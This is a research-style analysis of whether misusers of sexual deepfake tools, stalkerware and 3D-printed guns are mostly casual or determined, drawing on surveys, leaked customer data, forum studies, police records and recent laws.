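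The reverse also happens, and people who appear only once can put in a good deal of effort. MrDeepFakes, the large deepfake site that closed in 2025, had a forum where members could commission videos. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, found 830 paid requests from 707 buyers, over 90% of whom had posted exactly one. Sellers' advertised prices averaged $87.50, against as little as $1 for an image from a nudify site. One buyer supplied a few photographs of a woman, apparently his partner, reviewed an early sample, and received the finished video within a week. In a table like the one for Grok he would sit in the top row with the casual misusers. (Some of these buyers may have become regular customers out of sight, since most deals moved to private messages.)

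In the ten-country survey, respondents thought that paying someone to make deepfake pornography of an ordinary person deserved criminal punishment more than making it oneself. Umbach and colleagues suggest that people may see the extra effort as evidence of malice. That is a reasonable guess about some buyers, such as one who hoped a video would "humble" a woman with a big ego. But many others wanted sexual material of a celebrity they would never meet, and some described their commissions as works of art. These buyers spent time and money to get a video but seem to have given little thought to the harm.

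### MrDeepFakes before the easy tools

MrDeepFakes was mainly a video site. In November 2023, when convincing deepfakes were still difficult to make, it held 42,986 videos with more than 1.5 billion views in total. Only 1,880 people had uploaded them, although the site's forum had about 611,000 public profiles.

Han and colleagues report that 657 users, 0.1% of the total, uploaded over 95% of the videos. That percentage is correct for everyone with a profile, but most of them never uploaded anything. The 657 made up 35% of uploaders and averaged at least 62 videos each, while the other 1,223 uploaders averaged fewer than two.

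Even among uploaders, the Gini coefficient must have been at least 0.60, since 35% of them uploaded 95% of the videos. That is well above the figure for Grok. One likely reason is that making the videos took skill. The forum's guides and discussions show that members struggled to collect enough pictures of a face, learn complicated software and get access to powerful hardware. Once they had done all this, making a second video was much easier than making a first was for a newcomer. Grok's users didn't face these hurdles, so more of them could try it once.

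This fits the idea that easier tools spread misuse among more people, but the comparison can't prove it. The MrDeepFakes figures cover more than five years and the Grok figures only five weeks, and a longer period gives the most active people more time to build up a larger share of the total. The MrDeepFakes figures also measure who uploaded deepfakes rather than who made them. Users with a following on the site had a reason to post as much as possible, and some could earn money from it.

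Two of the uploaders, both specialists, together posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters who had little or no following on social media. The site's rules allowed only videos of celebrities, but nobody enforced them. Nearly all of these women's exposure on the site came from those two people, so for them it hardly mattered how many people in the wider population had tried a nudify app.

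### What a count of images leaves out

All of these records count each image equally, whether its maker deletes it the same evening or it spreads through a school. Of the 24 young people who told Thorn that they had made a deepfake nude, 65% had shared it and 30% had shared it with schoolmates. Grok posted every image publicly, where the target and her followers could see it. The median video on MrDeepFakes had about 14,300 views. A heavy user who keeps hundreds of images on his own computer may do less harm than a classmate who posts one, although he would be much more dangerous if he shared them.

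The counts also leave out viewers. In the three-country survey, 18% of adults had deliberately watched sexual deepfakes, more than five times as many as had made, shared or threatened to share them. Each viewer adds to the harm of an image someone else made, and an audience gives uploaders a reason to continue. Döring and Le (2026) point out that the usual counts also omit a second victim, the pornography performer whose body is used in a face-swapped video, normally without consent.

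Image counts barely capture threats, because a person can make many threats with one image. In the ten-country survey, as many people admitted threatening to share a deepfake as admitted creating one. Hedrih reports that 0.3% of respondents in the later survey had threatened to share altered images that did not exist. Blackmail with intimate images of any kind, real or fake, is far more common than these figures suggest. Policing Insight describes a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 14.5% had experienced it and 4.8% admitted doing it. Someone who uses one fake to extort money or obedience from a victim for several months would count as a one-time misuser in every dataset in this section.

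Someone who has made only one deepfake may also have a long record of abuse that involved no AI. Umbach and Henry found that over a tenth of adults in ten countries admitted taking, making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images without consent, and that most of those people had done more than one of these things. Likewise, in the Australian interviews, seven of the ten deepfake perpetrators had also abused real images.

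Public records differ most from surveys and Reddit posts in how close the perpetrator is to the victim. Public records consist mostly of pictures of strangers. Uploaders to MrDeepFakes mainly chose actors and musicians. On X, the Delft team classed 22.7% of targets as private individuals, but its AI model identified a target's public role correctly only 52% of the time, so the real share could be quite different. In the three-country survey, perpetrators most often targeted a current or former sexual partner. In half of the Reddit posts Le and Döring studied, the victim was a current or former friend or acquaintance of the perpetrator. Partners and relatives each appeared in 19% of the posts, and strangers in 28%. The posts are not a representative sample, since many came from women who had found deepfakes on a boyfriend's device, but they describe cases that no public site would have recorded.

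The surveys and the public records differ on how often sexual deepfakes show men. In the three-country survey, people who had shared sexual deepfakes were more likely to say that the images showed men (56%) than women (41%). But women were 81% of the targets on X, 89% on Civitai and 95% of the most frequent targets on MrDeepFakes. Some survey answers may be false. Many people may also send each other fakes of male friends as a joke, like the Australian who printed them on T-shirts for bucks' parties, and these may never reach a public site. If so, the surveys and the public records cover largely different people.

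In the Delft sample, repeat misusers had 857 cases, and accounts that appeared once had 669. If every case was equally harmful, the repeat misusers did more harm in total. But if the cases from accounts that appeared once were on average 1.3 times as harmful, those accounts did more. A fake of an ex-girlfriend that her colleagues see could easily be more than 1.3 times as harmful as a fake of a film star in a bikini. Nobody has yet checked whether people who make a single fake are more likely than heavy users to choose someone they know.

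## Are stalkerware users casual misusers or determined abusers?

Secretly installing stalkerware usually requires physical access to the victim's phone, although some abusers get in through the phone's iCloud account instead (Whittaker, *I've investigated 'stalkerware' for five years. Here's what I've learned*). People who misuse stalkerware therefore nearly always know their victim.

Estimates of how many people use stalkerware come from surveys, security companies that scan phones, and customer lists leaked by hackers, and they differ enormously. The true number matters for judging motive, because most users could be committed abusers if there are only a few tens of thousands of them, but probably are not if there are tens of millions.

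### What people admit

The best-known figure comes from the antivirus company NortonLifeLock, whose *Nearly Half of Americans Admit to ‘Stalking’ an Ex or Current Partner* (2020) reported that 10% of American adults had used an app to monitor a partner's or ex-partner's messages, calls, emails or photos. The figure was 15% for men and 6% for women. The company repeated the question in ten countries for its *2021 Norton Cyber Safety Insights Report Global Results* (2021) and again later that year. Roundy's *Stalkerware cases stabilize, but remain concerningly high* (2022) describes the results. Malwarebytes and Kaspersky, two other security companies, have published similar surveys in *Stalkerware activity drops as glaring spying problem is revealed* (2023) and *The State of Stalkerware in 2023* (2024), respectively.

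| Survey | Respondents | What they admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NortonLifeLock, December 2019 | 2,050 US adults | Using an app to monitor a partner's messages, calls, emails or photos | 10% |
| NortonLifeLock, February 2021 | 8,002 adults in ten countries who had had a partner | The same | 8% |
| NortonLifeLock, late 2021 | Adults in ten countries who had had a partner | The same | 7% |
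| Malwarebytes, 2023 | 1,000 people in the US and Canada | Installing monitoring software on a partner's device without permission | 13% |
| Kaspersky, January 2024 | 21,000 people in 21 countries | "Installing or setting parameters" on a partner's phone | 12% |

(Malwarebytes' wording could also mean 13% of those who monitored a partner without permission. But its figures for five kinds of monitoring add up to only 91%, so the 13% more likely refers to the whole sample.)

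At least one of the survey results must be off by several points, even though they look consistent. According to NortonLifeLock's *Norton Special Report Finds Young Americans Are Twice as Likely to Cyber Stalk*, 8% of Americans who had been in a relationship admitted using such an app in early 2021. That is about 6.5% of all Americans surveyed, compared with 10% fourteen months earlier. The share of people who have ever used one can hardly fall by a third in that time.

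The British figures have a similar problem. The Independent's *Almost one in 10 in relationship admit to using ‘stalkerware to monitor partner’* also gives the company's estimate that 5% of all British adults had used stalkerware. The two figures are consistent only if little more than half of British adults have ever had a partner, whereas 80% of the ten-country sample had.

The survey wording probably inflates the results. NortonLifeLock asked people whether they had "used an app" to monitor a partner without consent, and its press release called this stalkerware. Someone who read a partner's messages on a shared tablet might well have said yes. In the late 2021 survey, 7% of people who had had a partner said they had used such an app, but only 4% of respondents were very familiar with stalkerware and 83% were unfamiliar with it. Kaspersky's question was even vaguer because "setting parameters"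 could include turning on location sharing that both partners wanted.

The surveys suggest that easier kinds of snooping are more common, as opportunity theory predicts. In early 2021, 16% of people who had had a partner said they had looked through the partner's phone without consent, twice as many as had used an app. The most common reason for checking on a partner was "just curious", at 38%. But that figure covers everyone who had checked on a partner in any way, and people who made the effort to install an app may have had stronger motives.

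### What scans of phones find

Phone scans find far less stalkerware than the surveys suggest. Kaspersky counted 40,173 affected users worldwide in 2018, 66,927 in 2019, 29,312 in 2022 and 31,031 in 2023. Only 799 of the 2023 users were in the United States, where 10% of adults would be about 26 million people.

Kaspersky's count is a minimum. It covers only phones that run the company's security software, and only apps that meet the criteria of the Coalition Against Stalkerware, an international group of companies and charities. Such apps are much rarer on iPhones.

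A looser definition of stalkerware produces much larger numbers. In early 2020 NortonLifeLock said it had been detecting about 1,250 infected devices a month, but by May 2021 the figure was more than 250,000. The company reported 63% growth between September 2020 and May 2021, so most of the 200-fold difference probably comes from a change in what it counted. Roundy, the company's stalkerware specialist, later wrote that 1 in 13 Android devices worldwide had been infected in the past year. He also said 82% of apps capable of covert surveillance monitor only one sensor or channel. Many of these are call recorders, which people may well have installed on their own phones.

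The companies also disagree on the trend. Kaspersky's count fell by 39% from 2020 to 2021, while NortonLifeLock's rose during the part of that period for which it published figures.

Malwarebytes found a stalkerware-type app in 0.7% of its Android scans in the summer of 2020 and in 0.11% in June 2023. This seems to contradict its own survey, but the survey asked what people had ever done, while a scan shows only what is on a phone that day. If 10% of adults have each monitored one phone for three months at some point in the past ten years, the share of phones with stalkerware on any given day is

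10% × (0.25 ÷ 10) = 0.25%

which is within the range that Malwarebytes found. If the monitoring typically lasted two years, the share would be 2%, well above that range. So either most people who use stalkerware stop fairly soon, or fewer people have used it than the surveys suggest. A third possibility is that scans miss many infected phones, since abusers may choose apps that scanners don't recognize or remove the scanner.

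All three companies sell software that detects stalkerware, so they benefit when the problem looks large. This may help explain why "used an app" became "stalkerware" in a press release. Their data could still be accurate, and Kaspersky publishes a low count alongside its high survey figures.

### Leaked customer lists

Customer records are better evidence than surveys that people sought out these products. Whittaker, a reporter who has investigated the industry since 2020, counts at least 26 stalkerware operations that hackers have breached or that have exposed their own data since 2017.

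In February 2026 a hacker published 536,000 payment records from Struktura, a Ukrainian company allegedly behind several phone-tracking services. According to TechRadar's *Huge stalkerware data breach sees 500,000 records leaked by hacktivists*, the news site TechCrunch confirmed that the data were genuine, partly by matching invoice numbers to the vendor's checkout pages. A customer who paid more than once could appear several times, so the number of customers may be lower than 536,000.

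In an earlier, larger leak in February 2025, three related apps (Spyzie, Cocospy and Spyic) exposed about 3.2 million customer email addresses, according to Malwarebytes' *Stalkerware apps go dark after data breach* (2025). That is roughly 100 times the number of affected users Kaspersky found worldwide in 2023, though the addresses had presumably built up over several years.

Some leaks also include data on victims. *Catwatchful Spyware Breached Revealing Thousands of Records* (Gánem, 2025) reports about 62,000 customers and at least 26,000 victims for one Android app. *Stalkerware Vendor Hacked* (Schneier) quotes TechCrunch's figures for another, LetMeSpy, which had 26,000 customers and at least 13,000 compromised phones. Both apps had about two customers for every known victim, so many of the customers may never have monitored anyone, which would fit casual use. But LetMeSpy claimed to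 delete data after two months of inactivity, so some victims' records may have been deleted before the leak.

Customer lists don't show who was monitoring whom, and some of these customers were parents. Malwarebytes' *Catwatchful “child monitoring” app exposes victims’ data* uses the vendor's description of the product, "child monitoring". Such labels are often at least partly a cover. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) cites research by Molnar and Harkin, which found that several apps sold for monitoring children also promoted spying on partners. NortonLifeLock found a "Girlfriend Tracker" that relaunched as a family GPS tracker after someone flagged it for abuse. A vendor's marketing shows which customers it wanted, but not what share of its actual customers were parents.

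The Next Web's *1 in 10 Americans admit to using ‘stalkerware’ to monitor their partners* (2020) summarizes a 2018 study by Chatterjee and colleagues at Cornell, which found that most of the tools available for spying on a partner were dual-use apps for purposes such as child safety or finding a lost phone, rather than dedicated stalkerware. Most of these apps' users have done nothing wrong, so download numbers are a poor measure of misuse.

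### How suspicion becomes surveillance

Forum posts show more about motive than any of these counts. For *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020) collected more than 200,000 posts from five public forums where people discussed infidelity or phone monitoring. Two of the forums were mostly advertising for spyware. The researchers read a random sample of 250 threads from each of the other three, and found that 370 of those 750 threads were about using technology to invade a partner's privacy.

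Many people arrived on the forums upset and asking for advice, with no plan to spy. In about a third of the 370 threads, other members encouraged them to start monitoring or to go further. One person wrote that they couldn't believe their relationship had come to this. Within an hour, someone had told them to go into "full snoop mode" and suggested several ways to do it. Tseng and colleagues found only a handful of threads in which members talked someone out of monitoring. The researchers could not see what people did after reading the advice, so the study doesn't show how often encouragement led to surveillance.

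The forums suggest that a casual misuser can become a determined one. Some posters had glanced at an unlocked phone out of curiosity, found something suspicious, and come to the forum for a way to monitor the phone continuously. Others had tried one method, found that it didn't reveal enough, and wanted another. One poster asked for a drug that would keep a woman unconscious long enough to search her phone.

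These people behave like determined actors, but they may not see the result as harmful. Many argued that a partner's infidelity justified surveillance, much as some makers of sexual deepfakes decided that their victims were acceptable targets.

Most of them also had little technical skill. Tseng and colleagues recommend that designers plan for a "UI-bound adversary", a term from earlier research for an attacker who can use only a device's ordinary screens and menus. A partner who knows the passcode and is alone with the phone every night can do a lot with those. The few people with expertise mostly helped others. A self-described "heartbroken techie" shared code for recording every website a partner visited, and a member who claimed to be a computer security professional offered his services to anyone who wanted a more advanced attack.

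People who post on an infidelity forum are probably more suspicious and more persistent than someone who looked at a phone once and felt ashamed, and the study covered only public forums in English. The study is good evidence that persistent, unskilled misusers exist, but it can't show what share of stalkerware users they make up.

### Many acts against one person

The usual measures of concentration barely capture persistence against a single victim. Someone who monitors a partner for two years and someone who tries the app for a weekend each appear in a leaked customer list as one customer with one victim. In the formula for total harm, both have committed one act if an act means an installation, but the long-term user may have committed a thousand if it means each time they read the victim's messages.

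Suppose 100 people each install stalkerware on one partner's phone. Ninety stop after a week, and ten continue for two years. Each user has one victim, so the Gini coefficient for victims per user is 0. But the ten persistent users account for 7,300 of the 7,930 days of surveillance, or 92%, and the Gini coefficient for days per user is 0.82.

The real distribution of durations could look quite different. Nobody seems to have published one, although some leaked databases might contain the dates needed to work it out. Duration would also be an incomplete measure of harm, because a single location reading could help an abuser find a partner who has just fled, while months of surveillance that the victim never discovers and the abuser never acts on may do less damage.

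A heavy user of stalkerware may have only one victim and so never stand out in the data, unlike a heavy user of deepfake tools, who can be identified by the number of images they make.

### How often monitoring accompanies other abuse

If most monitoring takes place in relationships that are already violent or controlling, stalkerware mainly gives existing abusers another method. Otherwise, the casual view is closer to the truth. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) argues that invasions of privacy between partners are not confined to abusive relationships. But NNEDV, an American network of domestic violence organizations, warns in *Recent Survey Confirms Pervasive Stalking Behaviors that Survivors and Advocates have Reported for Years* that stalking often occurs along with other kinds of violence. Neither source gives the percentage of monitoring that takes place in abusive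 relationships.

The available figures measure how much abuse involves technology, not how many stalkerware users are abusers. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, found that 4,004 of the women who sought its help in 2019, about three quarters, had suffered abuse through technology, The Independent reports. This included harassment and sharing intimate images as well as tracking.

Monitoring can be common in abusive relationships even if most monitoring isn't part of wider abuse. Among 1,000 relationships, for example, 40 might be abusive in other ways, and 30 of those 40 might involve monitoring. If 40 of the 1,000 relationships involve monitoring, 75% of monitoring accompanies other abuse. If 100 do, the share is only 30%. The share therefore depends on how common monitoring is overall, and the surveys and scans give different estimates of that.

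Victim surveys offer a rough check on the estimate that 10% of adults have used an app to monitor a partner. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) cites an official American survey from 2016–17 in which 13.5% of women and 5.2% of men, or about 9% of adults, had been stalked by an intimate partner, with or without software. If the 10% estimate were right and each user had a different victim, there would be more victims of app monitoring than of all partner stalking. Secret surveillance that victims never discover could explain some of the difference. If it doesn't explain the rest, either the estimate is too high or much of the monitoring is not something victims would call stalking.

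Stalkerware can be part of much more serious abuse. Kaspersky warns victims not to delete it immediately, because the abuser may notice and become more dangerous. "Casual misuser" is a poor description of such an abuser, even if the app took only a few minutes to install.

### Action against vendors

Governments have rarely prosecuted stalkerware sellers. Kaspersky notes that installing it on someone's phone without consent is illegal, but that the person who installs it is held responsible, not the developer. US prosecutors secured a guilty plea from a vendor in January 2026, which *Stalkerware Vendor's Guilty Plea* (Lee, 2026) describes as a rare victory. The Federal Trade Commission had earlier banned another company, SpyFone, and its chief executive from the surveillance business.

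Leaks may have disrupted vendors more than the courts have. By May 2025 the company behind Spyzie, Cocospy and Spyic had taken them and other apps offline without explanation. Malwarebytes did not measure whether the apps' customers stopped monitoring or switched to another product.

Detections did fall around this time. Kaspersky's *Half of adults have experienced tech-enabled abuse, but most don’t recognize it* (2026) reports just over 34,000 affected users for 2024 and 2025 together, an average of about 17,000 a year and 45% below the 2023 figure. The guilty plea came too late to contribute, and the closure of Cocospy and its sister apps could have affected only the last part of the period. The fall might also reflect fewer people running Kaspersky's software, or abusers switching to ordinary phone features. Kaspersky had already noticed a rise in the use of legitimate apps to track partners.

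App stores may have had some effect earlier. NortonLifeLock reported more than 800 stalkerware apps in Google's store in 2020, and Google removed them. The major stores also blocked searches such as "catch my cheating girlfriend". Roundy thinks these measures partly explain why NortonLifeLock's detections stopped rising after March 2021. He also credits the end of lockdowns, because lockdowns had given people more opportunities to get hold of a partner's phone. The data don't show how much each factor contributed.

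Shutting down any single product would probably do little. Kaspersky detected 195 stalkerware apps in 2023, and the most common, TrackView, affected 13% of users. The top ten affected at most 58%. Ownership is more concentrated than product share, because one operator can sell the same software under many names. EFF, a digital-rights group, describes a network of differently branded apps with near-identical websites that was collecting data from at least 400,000 people. Shutting down a network like that could stop a lot of surveillance.

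Without stalkerware, some of its users would find other ways to monitor a partner. The methods discussed on the infidelity forums included shared phone plans, fake social media profiles, private investigators, and pressure on a partner to hand over passwords. In Kaspersky's survey, 9% of people admitted pressuring a partner to install a monitoring app. Removing stalkerware should deter people who are only curious, but someone who lives with the victim and is determined to watch them has many alternatives.

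## Do 3D-printed guns create new offenders or arm existing ones?

A printed gun requires a 3D printer, tools, ammunition and a lot of patience, which should put off most people who are only curious, whereas a partner who knows the passcode can install stalkerware in minutes. When Defense Distributed released the files for its plastic pistol in May 2013, people downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. But Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues (2024) searched police and media reports up to August 2023 for *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* and found only 14 cases worldwide that involved guns made almost entirely of plastic.

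The gap suggests that far more people were curious about printed guns than made one, although police miss many guns and downloading a file is not the same as misusing it. Those who do make one may be new offenders who would otherwise never have had a gun, or existing offenders who have found another source of weapons.

### What "ghost gun" figures count

"Ghost gun" is the popular name for any homemade gun without a serial number, whether or not it was printed. Many Americans have bought kits of factory-made parts, one of them deliberately left unfinished, and completed the work with ordinary tools. Others print that part and buy the rest, so most of the gun is conventional. Printed conversion parts make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically, so they are useful only to people who already have a gun.

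The best-known US statistics, from a Justice Department report, count homemade guns without specifying how many were 3D-printed. According to *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026), police reported to the federal government roughly 1,600 homemade guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and almost 27,500 in 2023. Some of the increase may reflect police getting better at recognizing and reporting such guns.

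An earlier federal count, which Schaufelbühl and colleagues cite, covers about 45,240 suspected homemade guns reported from 2016 to 2021. Only 692 of them, or 1.5%, turned up in investigations of homicide or attempted homicide. That is still a lot of cases, but the total doesn't show whether most of them involved printed guns or hardly any did.

### Would they have had another gun?

To judge whether a printer creates offenders, one has to ask what the same people would have done without it. They might have used an ordinary gun, switched to a less deadly weapon, or given up. The printer created an offender only if the person would have given up. The harm it added is

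added harm = harm done with printed guns − harm the same people would have done without them

Suppose 100 people each carry out one attack with a printed gun. Without printers, 70 would have used an ordinary gun, 20 would have used a knife, and 10 would have done nothing. In the terrorism data described earlier, knife attacks caused an average of 2.4 casualties and firearm attacks 4.1, so each knife attack counts as about 0.59 of a gun attack. The same people would have done about 82% as much harm without printers. Printers would therefore have added about 18% of the harm, although records would list all 100 attacks as printed-gun attacks.

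The added harm can even be negative. Someone who chooses an unreliable homemade gun over a factory-made one to send a political message may hurt fewer people than he would have otherwise.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the printer, so the evidence has to be indirect. Useful clues include whether someone who printed a gun already owned a conventional one, could have bought one legally, or knew someone who sold them illegally. These clues are limited because a rifle owner may still want a pistol that police cannot trace to him, and someone without a gun may not have tried hard to get one.

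### What police have found

Schaufelbühl and colleagues collected 186 cases that took place between 2014 and August 2023. About 46% came from newspapers, 43% from official announcements or conversations with experts, and 11% from blogs and social media. The team searched mainly in English, German, Spanish and French, which partly explains why 92% of the cases were in North America, Europe and Oceania.

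In 164 cases, police or other authorities seized guns, parts or equipment, with no report that anyone had fired the weapons. Four cases were offers to sell a gun, and three were buybacks, in which people hand in weapons for a reward. Seven cases fit no other category, including the use of printed weapons by rebels in Myanmar.

Someone fired a weapon in only eight cases (4%), including accidents. The study did not count injuries. In two of the eight, the printed item was a conversion part fitted to a conventional gun. In three others, the reports gave little detail beyond signs that someone had used a printer.

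The 4% figure does not show how often people fire printed guns. Reporters are more likely to cover a shooting than the discovery of a pistol in a drawer, which would make the figure too high. But police may not recognize a printed gun, or may not publicize that it was printed, which would make it too low.

Most reports included little about why people had made the weapons. Some cases involved drug trafficking, gangs or right-wing extremism. About a third of the seizures involved a single gun, and fewer than ten seizures involved more than ten guns. Many of the people with one gun could have been hobbyists who broke the law merely by making it. Printers create new offenders in that narrow sense, particularly in countries where making any gun without permission is a crime, but a hobbyist who never shoots at anyone adds little to the harm.

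A count of weapons can be misleading, as one buyback shows. A man wrote on social media that he had handed in a pile of printed guns and parts for $21,000 in gift cards, after spending about $50 on materials. He had apparently made them only to hand them in, so a count of surrendered weapons would have exaggerated how much the buyback disarmed the public. The organizers later changed the rules.

If people print guns because they can't get ordinary ones, countries with strict gun laws should have more cases per person, but only some do. Canada had about 0.10 cases per 100,000 people and Australia about 0.06, compared with about 0.02 in the United States, where guns are easier to buy. Most European countries also have strict laws, but their rates were below 0.01. Differences in how often police publicize cases could account for much of this variation.

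Guns built from factory-made parts around a printed one were most common in the United States, where only that part is regulated. In Europe and Oceania, where the law often controls other parts too, people more often made guns that needed no regulated parts. Makers therefore seem to adapt to local law, but this doesn't show that they would have gone without a gun if they couldn't have printed one. The American cases suggest that some people print guns even where ordinary ones are easy to buy.

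### Right-wing extremists

People who want a gun for political violence are the clearest candidates for determined actors. A worldwide dataset of right-wing extremists, compiled from newspapers in six languages, court records and police documents, covers 35 incidents between January 2017 and June 2024. Only two happened before 2020, and 11 in 2023.

In 12 of the 35 incidents, people had only digital files. The other 23 involved an attempt, successful or not, to make or obtain a printed weapon or parts. Police or the media linked 19 of the 35 to violent plans, ranging from racial intimidation to attacks on places of worship. Most of the plans described ended in an arrest. The published totals do not include how many weapons were fired or how many people were hurt.

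The dataset's author identified four motives, which can overlap:

| Motive | What it means | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolism | The gun is a political statement | Not counted |
| Extra weapons | The person also had conventional guns | 6 of 23 |
| Lack of alternatives | The person wanted to avoid gun laws or could not get an ordinary gun | 17 |
| Money | The person made guns or parts to sell | 5 |

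The 17 cases are the best evidence that printers give some people a weapon they would not otherwise have. They include an American whose burglary conviction barred him from owning a gun. But people who wanted a printed gun as an alternative may still have had other options. A 17-year-old in Britain asked an undercover officer for either of two printed models or a sawn-off shotgun, and evidently did not care which he got.

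In 13 of the 19 violent plans, a printed gun was the only type of gun the person had in mind. Explosives featured in 11 of the 19, so at least five of those 13 plans also involved explosives. Taking away the printer would therefore not have left everyone unarmed, which weakens the evidence that the printer mattered.

Other extremists had no obvious need to print guns. A US soldier who had written about driving Black and brown people out of four counties had a printed gun and two conventional ones, and nothing barred him from buying more legally. The men who attacked a youth camp in Norway in 2011 and mosques in Christchurch in 2019 worried that buying guns would alert the authorities, but they took precautions and used conventional guns, killing 69 and 51 people respectively.

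Britain had nine of the 35 incidents, more than any other country. One possible reason is that its strict gun laws make ordinary guns hard to get. Another is that British prosecutors can use terrorism law against people who have only the files, as they did in three of the nine cases. The count therefore partly reflects how early the police can step in.

### Two killings

On 9 October 2019, a gunman tried to force his way into a synagogue in the German city of Halle. When he failed, he killed a passer-by and then a man at a Turkish restaurant. He had brought six guns. Five were homemade, and some of those had printed parts. Publications initially reported that he had used the partly printed guns in the attack. Schaufelbühl and colleagues say this was untrue, and the publications corrected their articles.

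In his manifesto, he listed proving that improvised weapons work as one of his aims, and he chose them even though he had a conventional gun and knew the improvised ones might fail. 3D printing doesn't seem to have increased the number of people he killed. But he hoped to encourage others who couldn't get factory-made guns, so any added harm would come from people who copied him.

Lieb reports that, according to police, a printed gun was likely used to kill Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the American health insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York in December 2024. In August 2026 Luigi Mangione admitted the killing and pleaded guilty to two federal counts of stalking. He faces up to life in prison at his federal sentencing on 18 December, according to ABC7 New York's *Luigi Mangione's state murder trial adjourned* (2026).

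New York State is still pursuing its own charges against Luigi Mangione, including second-degree murder and criminal possession of a weapon (Max, 2026, *Luigi Mangione admitted to killing Brian Thompson*). His lawyers want the state case dismissed as double jeopardy, meaning a second prosecution for the same offence. Prosecutors replied in October that the murder charge addresses a different harm, according to Law360's *DA Pans Mangione's Double Jeopardy Bid In NY Murder Case*. The judge has set 10 December as the next possible court date.

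Mangione's guilty plea establishes that he killed Thompson, but not whether he would have done it without a 3D-printed gun. A gun with no serial number and no background check may have helped him avoid attention. But a man who stalks and kills a chosen victim is a determined actor, and many such killers have used ordinary guns. The case shows that a printed gun can work well enough for an assassination, which nobody had clearly demonstrated before.

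### Australians who buy gun files

Police records contain little information about people who buy files and never come under suspicion. Voce and Morgan (2026), in *The availability and purchase of digital firearms products among online Australians*, surveyed 9,951 adults in November 2024 for the Australian Institute of Criminology, a government research body. Only 2.4% had seen files or blueprints for sale on the public internet, and 0.9% had seen them on the darknet, a part of the internet that requires special software and hides users' identities.

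Only 114 people, or 1.1%, said that they or someone they knew had ever bought or traded such files. These respondents differed sharply from the 9,538 who said no.

| | Reported a purchase by themselves or someone they knew | Reported none |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 69.8% | 30.1% |
| Contact with the justice system as an adult | 21.4% | 8.8% |
| The same, for a violent offence | 10.6% | 1.4% |
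| Violent towards someone in the past year | 16.9% | 2.3% |
| Own a gun without a licence | 9.7% | 0.2% |
| Deliberately viewed fringe or radical content in the past year | 22.7% | 5.0% |

This supports the view that files attract people who already offend. But nearly four in five people in the first column reported no contact with the justice system as adults, so it doesn't suggest that most buyers are criminals. They were also more likely than others to have a job and a university degree. Of the 37 respondents who admitted owning a gun without a licence, 23 said nobody they knew had bought files, so files are not the only route to an illegal gun.

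A serious limitation of the survey is that Voce and Morgan asked about respondents and their acquaintances in a single question, because buying the files is a crime in parts of Australia. The table therefore describes the people who answered, who may not be the buyers. Of the 114, 78 reported a darknet purchase, but only 27 had used or tried to use the darknet in the past year. Some of the purchases may have been older, and others must have been made by someone else.

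Mistaken answers are another possible explanation. If 1% of respondents wrongly answered yes, they would produce about 100 supposed purchases, almost as many as the survey found. People who tick yes carelessly might also tick yes to questions about violence, darknet use and unlicensed guns, which would create false links between all these answers.

The survey did not ask whether anyone had printed a gun from the files or fired one. Voce and Morgan mention a more serious case, in which Queensland police recovered a printed gun allegedly linked to an attempted murder in which a man was shot in the head.

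### Hobbyists, sellers, gangs and lone attackers

Whether a printer adds much harm depends largely on who is using it.

| Group | Evidence of involvement | Could they get an ordinary gun? | What a printer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Large, mostly lawful community in the US | Usually in the US, less often elsewhere | A pastime, and designs that others can use |
| Sellers | 4 of the 186 police and media cases; 5 of the 35 extremist incidents | Some also had conventional guns | Weapons for people who can't make their own |
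| Gangs | Some of the larger seizures | Often, through illegal markets | Guns that are harder to trace |
| Lone attackers and small cells | Many of the 19 violent extremist plans | Some had them, others were barred or lacked contacts | A way to get a gun without a licence or a dealer |

Hobbyists probably do the least direct harm, but their designs and advice are available to everyone else. Many prominent hobbyists have condemned extremists' use of printed guns. Gun-printing hobbyists resemble those who share image models online, except that making a gun from a file takes far more work than running a model.

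Sellers spare buyers that work. A West Virginia man sold more than 600 printed conversion parts, over three times the number of cases in the police and media study, and was sentenced to five years in prison. One of his customers was a US Air Force sergeant who killed two people and injured three in California in 2020. It is unclear from court documents and news reports whether the sergeant used the part in his attacks. Even if he did, he must already have had a gun to put it in, so the seller would have made an armed man more dangerous rather than created a new attacker.

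People who sell printed guns may also own conventional ones, as the leader of one French-led network did. When police arrested the leader in Belgium in January 2024, they found eight printers, seven printed guns, and 24 conventional handguns and long guns. The group wanted to arm the public against what it saw as a totalitarian state.

Gangs have less reason to print. Voce and Morgan note that organized criminals have yet to fully embrace printed guns, though police have seized some from Australian motorcycle gangs. Price is not a decisive advantage for buyers either. In the four sale offers in the police and media study, prices ranged from €900 to €2,500 per gun, below the average darknet price for a comparable conventional weapon but not cheap. For a gang that already has a supplier, the main benefit of a printed gun is that police will struggle to trace it.

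3D printers probably matter most to isolated people who have no licence and no criminal contacts. Voce and Morgan point out that such people may struggle to buy illegal guns through the usual channels. The records also contain the least information about them, because they often have no history that would bring them to police attention. None of the datasets shows how many of them would have given up on getting a gun if they hadn't had a printer.

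Very few people in any of these groups look like casual misusers. Casual misuse is most plausible with conversion parts, which are quick to print and fit and may tempt a gun owner who would never build a whole gun. The records don't show how many buyers just wanted to try one out.

### New laws on printers and files

Lieb, citing the campaign group Everytown, reports that by mid-2026 eleven US states prohibited most printed guns and six more required serial numbers on them. New York and California have gone further by regulating the printers themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in May 2026, and California followed in September.

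The New York and California laws both require new printers to detect and refuse designs for guns. Software would compare each print job with a library of gun parts and reject close matches. New York's requirement will not take effect before 2029, and will be delayed further if experts decide the technology isn't ready. Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reports that California's main requirement has to wait for ASTM, a body that sets technical standards, and that existing machines are exempt.

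New York's law also bans selling or distributing the files, according to The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026). Possessing them is a crime if the owner intends to make guns without a manufacturer's licence. Licensed gun businesses can still buy printers without the blocking technology.

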